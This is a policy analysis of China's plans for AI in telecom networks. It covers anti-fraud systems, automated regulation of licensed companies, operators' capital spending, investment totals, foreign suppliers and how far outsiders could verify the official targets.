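The attack on SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, illustrates the problem. In April 2025 the company discovered that hackers had taken SIM card data belonging to more than 23 million customers. Investigators found malware that had been in its systems for years, but the firewall logs didn't go back far enough to establish whether other data had leaked during much of that time. Better AI can't analyse records that an operator has deleted, so the ICT five-year plan is sensible to include longer-term work on log retention and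 security audits, along with drills and evaluations of AI in network defence.

Fraud is a more familiar problem for ordinary customers. A fraud gang's SIM card might make 300 short calls a day to strangers and receive almost none. A simple rule can catch that, so the gang may spread the calls over 30 cards. A model can still link the cards if they move between the same phones or came from the same shop. But delivery drivers and recruiters also call many strangers, so an operator should ask the customer to confirm their identity before cutting off a suspicious number.

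The five-year plan proposes a large model for fighting fraud, a laboratory, AI assistants for the public and a system that combines several kinds of data to detect risks. It doesn't specify whether this system would analyse the content of calls. Software on the phone could listen for a typical scam, such as a caller who claims to be a police officer and demands a transfer, and warn the user without sending the recording anywhere. Only the operator can see calling patterns, so analysing them would complement detection on the phone.

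China has reported blocking large numbers of fraudulent calls and messages, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. The Ministry of Public Security reported that the authorities blocked 2.75 billion fraudulent calls and 2.28 billion messages in 2023. These figures cover every blocking method, including simple blacklists, and they rise when fraudsters make more attempts. Financial losses and the number of victims would be better measures, but they also depend on other factors. For example, police have arrested more than 53,000 Chinese suspects from scam centres in northern Myanmar, which must have prevented many calls.

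Figures from the Indian operator Airtel come closer to measuring the effect. Airtel introduced AI spam warnings in September 2024 and later began blocking fraudulent websites. In 2025 it cited government figures showing that the value of fraud losses on its network fell by 68.7% between September 2024 and June 2025, while the number of reported incidents fell by 14.3%. The difference suggests that fewer people lost very large sums, though a few big cases can greatly change a monthly total. Airtel published no comparison with customers of other operators, whose losses may also have fallen.

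### "Using the network to manage the network"

MIIT also wants to automate part of its own work, under the slogan 以网管网, "using the network to manage the network". More than 100,000 Chinese companies hold licences for telecom services, from call centres to web hosting, and officials can inspect only a small share of them each year. MIIT's development department describes an online "decision-making hub" that would display data, assess trends and warn of risks.

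The ICT five-year plan sets out three projects for state supervision. AI would answer applicants' questions and help officials process licences. Regulators would use a national data platform to supervise the most important services, and the provincial communications administrations would have access to it. MIIT would keep a digital file on each company and use models to look for signs of violations.

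Suppose a company is licensed to run a customer-service call centre. If its lines carry almost no incoming calls but thousands of outgoing ones, it may be renting them to telemarketers. An AI model could detect this pattern within a day, while an annual inspection might miss it. But the company could have an innocent reason, such as a product recall, so an official would have to ask before acting.

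The Administrative Penalty Law already requires officials to review records from electronic monitoring equipment before using them as evidence. The rule suits traffic cameras, whose pictures a driver can inspect and dispute. It is less clear how a company could challenge a risk score based on its network traffic, complaints against it and its similarity to past offenders. The plan calls for real-time detection of violations but doesn't say whether companies will be able to see or correct their files.

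Automated supervision could also favour large companies, which have staff to keep their data in the form MIIT expects. A small company's missing report may look much like an attempt to hide something. MIIT could test for this bias by having officials inspect some companies at random, as well as those the model selects. The random inspections would also show how many violations the model misses.

### What the law already requires

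Most of the proposals above are aims, but several build on duties that companies already have.

| Subject | Duty now | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | No general duty to hold a GB/Z 185 code | Registration, look-up and monitoring of agents; a mandatory code, according to SESEC |
| Network equipment | A licence before certain equipment may connect to public networks | Tests of AI functions and network agents |
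| Network security | Protection against attacks; at least six months of network logs | AI detection, drills and evaluations |
| Fraud | Real-name registration, monitoring of suspicious SIM cards, blocking of falsified numbers | Large models and AI assistants |
| Supervision of companies | Licences and annual reports | Digital files and automatic detection of violations |

Under a law in force since December 2022, an operator that seriously neglects its anti-fraud duties can face a fine of up to 5 million yuan and lose its licence. Operators can use any technology that works to meet these duties, so one with good conventional filters wouldn't break the law by not using a large model.

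According to China Policy, the May opinions support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so standards could become binding in those fields first. Telecoms aren't on that list, although a network agent's mistake could cut off hospitals and emergency calls. For now, operators' agents fall under general network security duties, and MIIT would need to issue another rule to require risk tests before an agent takes control of a live network.

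## Who carries out the guidelines and how progress can be checked

MIIT's development department doesn't assign tasks to particular companies or set dates for progress reports, so provincial offices and the operators have to turn the tasks into projects with schedules and budgets.

### From a ministry document to an operator's budget

Shanghai's economy commission and communications administration sent an earlier broadband plan directly to the local branches of the three operators, the mast company China Tower and the city's cable company (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *关于印发《上海“双千兆宽带城市”加速度三年行动计划（2021-2023年）》的通知*, 2020). The operators had to draw up their own detailed plans and report progress every quarter from January 2021.

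A local version can also bring in organisations that MIIT doesn't control. When the Shanghai Communications Administration adapted the national opinions on sharing telecom infrastructure in 2023, it issued its version jointly with 16 other bodies, including the local power company and the regional railway group. Operators need the power company for electricity and the railway group for cable routes along the tracks.

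Equipment makers mostly take part through the operators' tenders. An operator typically tests a new router in one or two provinces, writes the functions it wants into a national tender, and then has its provincial branches install the winning product. Until an AI function appears in a tender, Huawei or ZTE can only guess how many customers will pay for it. Pan Helin, the economist on MIIT's expert committee, told 每日经济新闻 that the hardware upgrade would bring equipment makers a lot of orders. He also called for national facilities where companies can test products before mass production.

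Some pilots are already under way. China Unicom built a small optical-switching network at a computing centre in Lingang, Shanghai, and found that mixing optical and electrical switching cut the average time per training step by up to 8.5%, 新华网 reports. This is a useful gain, but 8.5% is the best case, and a larger cluster may give a different result.

The operators also answer to the state as their owner. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission assesses their executives every year, and the result affects the executives' pay. All three operators received an A for 2025, according to IT之家's *2025 年度国资委大考* (2026). China Unicom received its A despite cutting capital spending by 12% that year, so investing less evidently doesn't rule out the top grade.

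Since 2023 the commission's main indicators have been profit and five ratios, including return on equity and labour productivity. Building ahead of demand tends to lower return on equity, at least for the first few years. The commission's head, Cheng Fubo, visited China Telecom in August 2026 and told it to build networks and computing "moderately ahead" of demand but also to improve efficiency and find new sources of growth, 钛媒体 reports. Building ahead can make it harder to improve efficiency, for example when an edge site is half empty.

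### Shrinking budgets and a promise without a sum

MIIT promises "multiple funding channels", which the development department says will support research and development of key technologies and products for network intelligence. This could help a company designing an optical switch or a network agent, but it doesn't obviously cover fibre, edge servers or their electricity. The department doesn't name the channels, say who may apply or explain how the central government and the provinces would share the cost.

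Operators will probably pay for most of the network construction. In November, Pan told 每日经济新闻 that money for the next generation of networks would come mainly from the government and state-owned companies, especially the operators, which would have considerable freedom in how they spent it. He was talking mostly about 6G and warned against investing heavily before the technology is clear.

The operators are cutting capital spending. China Telecom planned to spend 73 billion yuan in 2026, down 9.2% from 80.4 billion, according to Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026). China Unicom's capital spending fell from 74.2 billion yuan in 2022 to 54.2 billion in 2025. Caixin's *China Unicom Slashes Spending, Pivots Harder to AI* (2026) reports a further cut of nearly 8%, to about 50 billion.

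Both companies are moving money to computing as they cut capital spending. Tomás reports in *China Unicom cuts capex, boosts AI infra spending* that China Unicom has set aside more than 35% of its 2026 budget for computing. That is at least 17 billion yuan, which leaves at most about 33 billion for everything else, including the network. The guidelines' computing tasks therefore fit the operators' plans better than tasks that require new equipment at thousands of network sites.

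Slow revenue growth helps explain the cuts. Telecom revenue grew by only 0.7% in 2025, to 1.75 trillion yuan, while business volume grew by 9.1% at constant prices, according to 工业和信息化部's *2025年我国电信业务总量同比增长9.1%* (2026). Operators therefore earned about 8% less per unit of service. Revenue from mobile data, their largest product, fell by 3.1%.

### What the investment totals include

Much larger sums appear in reports on Chinese AI infrastructure, but they measure different things.

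| Figure | Period | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, 73 billion yuan | 2026 | All the company's capital spending | Other companies |
| China Unicom, about 50 billion | 2026 | All the company's capital spending | Other companies |
| ICT five-year plan, 3.8 trillion | 2026–2030 | Information infrastructure, with data from operators and larger internet companies | Smaller internet companies |
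| Bloomberg, about 2 trillion | Five years from 2026 | A state-led network of data centres | Spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent |
| Bloomberg, at least 5 trillion | Five years from 2026 | The same network plus work on the power grid | Probably the same private spending |

The 3.8 trillion yuan in the ICT five-year plan is only 2.7% more than the 3.7 trillion of the previous five years. After inflation there may be no increase, so MIIT is mainly planning for companies to spend the money on different things.

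The three operators would probably supply little more than a third of this total. China Mobile, the largest, planned to spend 151.2 billion yuan in 2025. If it spent the same in 2026, the three together would invest about 274 billion that year, or 1.4 trillion over five years at that rate, although company accounts and MIIT's statistics may define investment differently. Most of the rest would have to come from internet companies, whose budgets MIIT doesn't control.

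Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, published the day before the guidelines, relies on unnamed sources and describes a draft that could still change. The state planning commission and other agencies were drafting the plan, and China Mobile and China Telecom would be among the state firms running most of the data centres. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. A data centre run by China Mobile could count towards both Bloomberg's 2 trillion and MIIT's 3.8 trillion, so the two totals should not be added.

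Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that when officials launched guidelines on data infrastructure in January 2025, they already projected investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years. That matches the amount Bloomberg reports, but the two figures may not refer to the same money. The officials were estimating how much investment the policy would prompt, while Bloomberg describes a programme that the state would largely finance. If Bloomberg is right about the bonds, that financing would be new.

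Trivium calls the sum, about 60 billion dollars a year, "peanuts" beside the 760 billion dollars that the largest American cloud companies are set to invest in 2026. This compares a Chinese state programme with private American companies. MIIT's broader total is about 112 billion dollars a year at the exchange rate in Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026). The American companies would still spend nearly seven times as much, even though MIIT's total also covers telecom networks. Bloomberg notes that data centres are cheaper to build in China, which narrows the gap somewhat.

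第一财经 reports another figure, 7 trillion yuan, as an estimate of the total output that the new communications network will generate among suppliers and customers over five years. This figure is not investment, and such estimates count the same value repeatedly as it passes from a chip maker to an equipment maker and then to an operator.

### What the later plans add

The ICT five-year plan includes monitoring and mid-term and final evaluations. The mid-term evaluation would normally fall around 2028, the last year of the guidelines, which would be a convenient time to publish results for both the plan and the guidelines.

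It also sets numerical targets for some things that the guidelines only encourage. Operators are to build 500,000 new 5G-Advanced base stations by 2030 and increase the number of ports for 50G-PON, the fastest type of fibre access, from 20,000 to 1 million. Main urban districts should offer peak mobile upload speeds of 1 Gbps. Anyone with a suitable phone could test the upload speed, although a single fast result wouldn't show what customers get at busy times.

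The November network plan contains more projects. It calls for a new national backbone of eight north–south and eight east–west routes, trials of 1.6 terabits per second on links between computing hubs, and network upgrades at 60,000 industrial companies. It also provides for a single national platform to monitor and schedule computing power. The published text is abridged, so the full version may contain unpublished quotas or sums.

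The plan puts more pressure on the operators than the guidelines do. According to MIIT's commentary, the operators must specify their measures, set a schedule and increase investment. The government will also strengthen assessments of how well they serve national strategy. If this counted for enough in the assessments, a manager could defend a network node that loses money, but the commentary doesn't specify how much it will count. The operators normally announce their budgets in March. If China Telecom and China Unicom cut theirs again in March 2027, the new assessment will have had little effect on total spending.

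MIIT and other departments are to track major projects and investment progress. According to 第一财经, the state planning commission is working on a "2+3+N" arrangement that would bring together two power-grid companies, the three telecom operators and several computing companies. This could prevent some expensive mistakes, such as finishing a data centre two years before its grid connection is ready.

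The plan also offers operators free help, such as land, radio spectrum and better access to other companies' poles, ducts and tunnels. 新华网 reports that the government also wants to advance a telecom law. China still regulates the sector mainly through State Council regulations from 2000. A law could turn some of the plan's aims into legal duties.

### Local follow-up

Few local measures so far can be traced to the June guidelines. Two days after their release, the federation of industry and commerce in Dalian reposted the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's notice for local companies, but the repost doesn't commit anyone to act. Shanghai's plan for L4 networks is more substantial, but it came out four months before the guidelines.

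On 31 July, Chongqing issued an AI plan for 2026–2030. 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) aims for core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan and more than 90% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2030. The 90% target is the same as the State Council's national goal for 2030. Cities have good reason to copy numbers from the State Council, because it outranks MIIT and the guidelines contain few numbers.

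The one-millisecond target is the most likely to produce local projects, because provincial offices are already inspecting lines under MIIT's "millisecond computing" campaign. Network autonomy depends more on the operators' head offices, which choose the software.

### What the guidelines mean for foreign suppliers

The network equipment makers Ericsson and Nokia were losing business in China well before 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *China’s telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson* describes a collapse in their sales. Ericsson's workforce in Northeast Asia, which includes Japan and South Korea, fell from about 14,000 in mid-2021 to roughly 9,500 a few years later. MIIT's explanation does not ban foreign equipment, but the November plan calls for supply chains increasingly under Chinese control, and a state-owned operator would need a strong reason to choose a foreign supplier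 for a new AI function in its core network.

The draft that Bloomberg describes would reserve at least 80% of the technology in the new data centres for local suppliers. The ICT five-year plan sets no such percentage. In May 2026, nine types of Chinese AI chip passed an official security review, which makes them easier to sell to sensitive users. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had not begun shipping its H200 chip to China by June, despite American approval.

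Foreign companies have better prospects in services. Since 2024, a pilot scheme has let them fully own certain data-centre and internet-access businesses in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan, and the government has promised in its five-year plan to extend such pilots to more places and services. A foreign company could therefore own a Chinese data centre that runs on Huawei chips.

Members of USITO, the American trade association, may have the most influence while MIIT is still designing its tests, because a test based on one supplier's interface can exclude other suppliers even if it has no nationality requirement. Global Trade Alert rates the guidelines "likely harmful" to foreign commercial interests. That is a reasonable guess about the direction of their effect, but MIIT has announced no specific subsidy whose harm could be measured.

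### How the previous five-year plan turned out

MIIT has a good record of meeting numerical targets for networks. Its plan for 2021–2025, *“十四五”信息通信行业发展规划* (2021), had 20 main indicators. The table compares seven of them with the 2025 results reported in the new five-year plan.

| Indicator | 2020 | Target for 2025 | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G base stations per 10,000 people | 5 | 26 | 34 |
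| Share of users on 5G | 15% | 56% | 85.7% |
| Gigabit broadband customers | 6.4 million | 60 million | 240 million |
| Devices connected to networks | 3.2 billion | 4.5 billion | 5.4 billion |
| PUE of new large data centres | 1.4 | Below 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Infrastructure investment over five years | 2.5 trillion yuan | 3.7 trillion yuan | 3.7 trillion yuan |
| Industry revenue | 2.64 trillion yuan | 4.3 trillion yuan | 3.8 trillion yuan |

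The operators had four times as many gigabit customers as planned, which suggests that the target was cautious. They can also add gigabit customers by moving people to a faster package, whether or not those people need the speed. Revenue, which depends on what customers will pay, fell 12% short of its target. MIIT's revenue target for 2030, 4.1 trillion yuan, is lower than its old target for 2025.

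China had just over 1.15 million 5G base stations when the earlier plan came out. MIIT official Xie Cun attributed part of this success to local governments planning sites, opening up public property and offering cheaper electricity (齐, 2021, *工信部就“十四五”信息通信行业发展规划举行新闻发布会*). The November plan promises similar help.

The result for computing power is hard to check because MIIT changed the measure. The earlier plan set a target of 300 EFLOPS for all computing power in data centres, but the new plan lists only intelligent computing power, which can't be compared with the old target.

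The 2030 target for 5G, 50 base stations per 10,000 people, also looks cautious. China added about 152,000 base stations between the end of June and the end of September 2026, bringing the total to 5.254 million, or about 37 per 10,000 people. At that pace it would reach the target in the second half of 2029, more than a year early.

### Grading networks and computing services

MIIT plans to organise trials with the operators and to study grading systems for network intelligence and AI computing services. The November plan also calls for evaluation indicators, technical standards, test datasets and an open testing platform, but it doesn't specify who will award the grades or whether the public will see them.

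The operators have the best data and a strong interest in the result, and China Mobile led the drafting of the autonomous-network standards. A company that helps write a test knows what to prepare for, and if the test data are public, a developer can train a model on the answers. The testers could keep some of the data secret and replace it regularly. The testers, rather than the operators, could also choose which provinces to examine, so that an operator couldn't submit only its best network.

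A grade for network intelligence should also show whether customers benefit. For example, one operator might handle 95% of faults automatically and restore service in 40 minutes on average, while another handles 70% automatically and takes 25 minutes. The first network is more autonomous, but most customers would prefer the second. Publishing both the automation rate and the average restoration time would prevent an operator from improving its grade while making service worse for customers.

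Computing services need different measures. A customer who rents 64 AI cards wants to know how long the job will wait, how often it will fail and what the finished job will cost. Testers could find out by anonymously ordering the same standard job from each provider. Grading providers by the number of cards they own would be easier but much less useful to the customer.

### Which targets outsiders could check

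The table covers the 2028 targets in the guidelines and the most relevant 2030 targets in the ICT five-year plan. "Partly" means an outsider could check some of the underlying figures but not the national total.

| Target | Measure | Baseline | Latest value | Who reports it | Could an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level network autonomy, initial stage (2028) | No level or share of networks specified | None published | No national figure; China Mobile reports 21 uses at L4 (August 2026) | Operators | No, unless they publish their scores and weights |
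| "Internationally advanced" operations and services (2028) | None specified | None published | None | Probably MIIT | No |
| More than 30 high-value uses (2028) | A count, without published criteria | None published | 21, if China Mobile's L4 uses qualify | Operators, probably MIIT later | Partly, if MIIT publishes a list |
| At least 75% one-millisecond coverage (2028) | A percentage, but not clear of what | None published; an earlier campaign aimed for 70% by 2027 | No national figure | Operators and provincial communications administrations | Partly, by testing individual lines |
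| 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power (2030) | Peak speed, precision not stated | 1,590 (2025) | 2,185 (September 2026) | MIIT | Partly, from companies' own figures |
| 3.8 trillion yuan of infrastructure investment (2026–2030) | Five-year total | 3.7 trillion (2021–2025) | No running total | MIIT | Partly, from listed companies' accounts |
| 50 5G base stations per 10,000 people (2030) | Stations divided by population | 34 (2025) | About 37 (September 2026, calculated) | MIIT | Partly, from operators' reports |
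| PUE below 1.2 at new large data centres (2030) | Total electricity divided by electricity for computing | 1.25 (2025) | None since the baseline | MIIT, with data from data centres | Only with access to the meters |
| 17% less carbon dioxide per unit of telecom business (2026–2030) | Emissions divided by business volume | A 6% fall listed for 2025 | None since the baseline | MIIT | Partly, from operators' sustainability reports |
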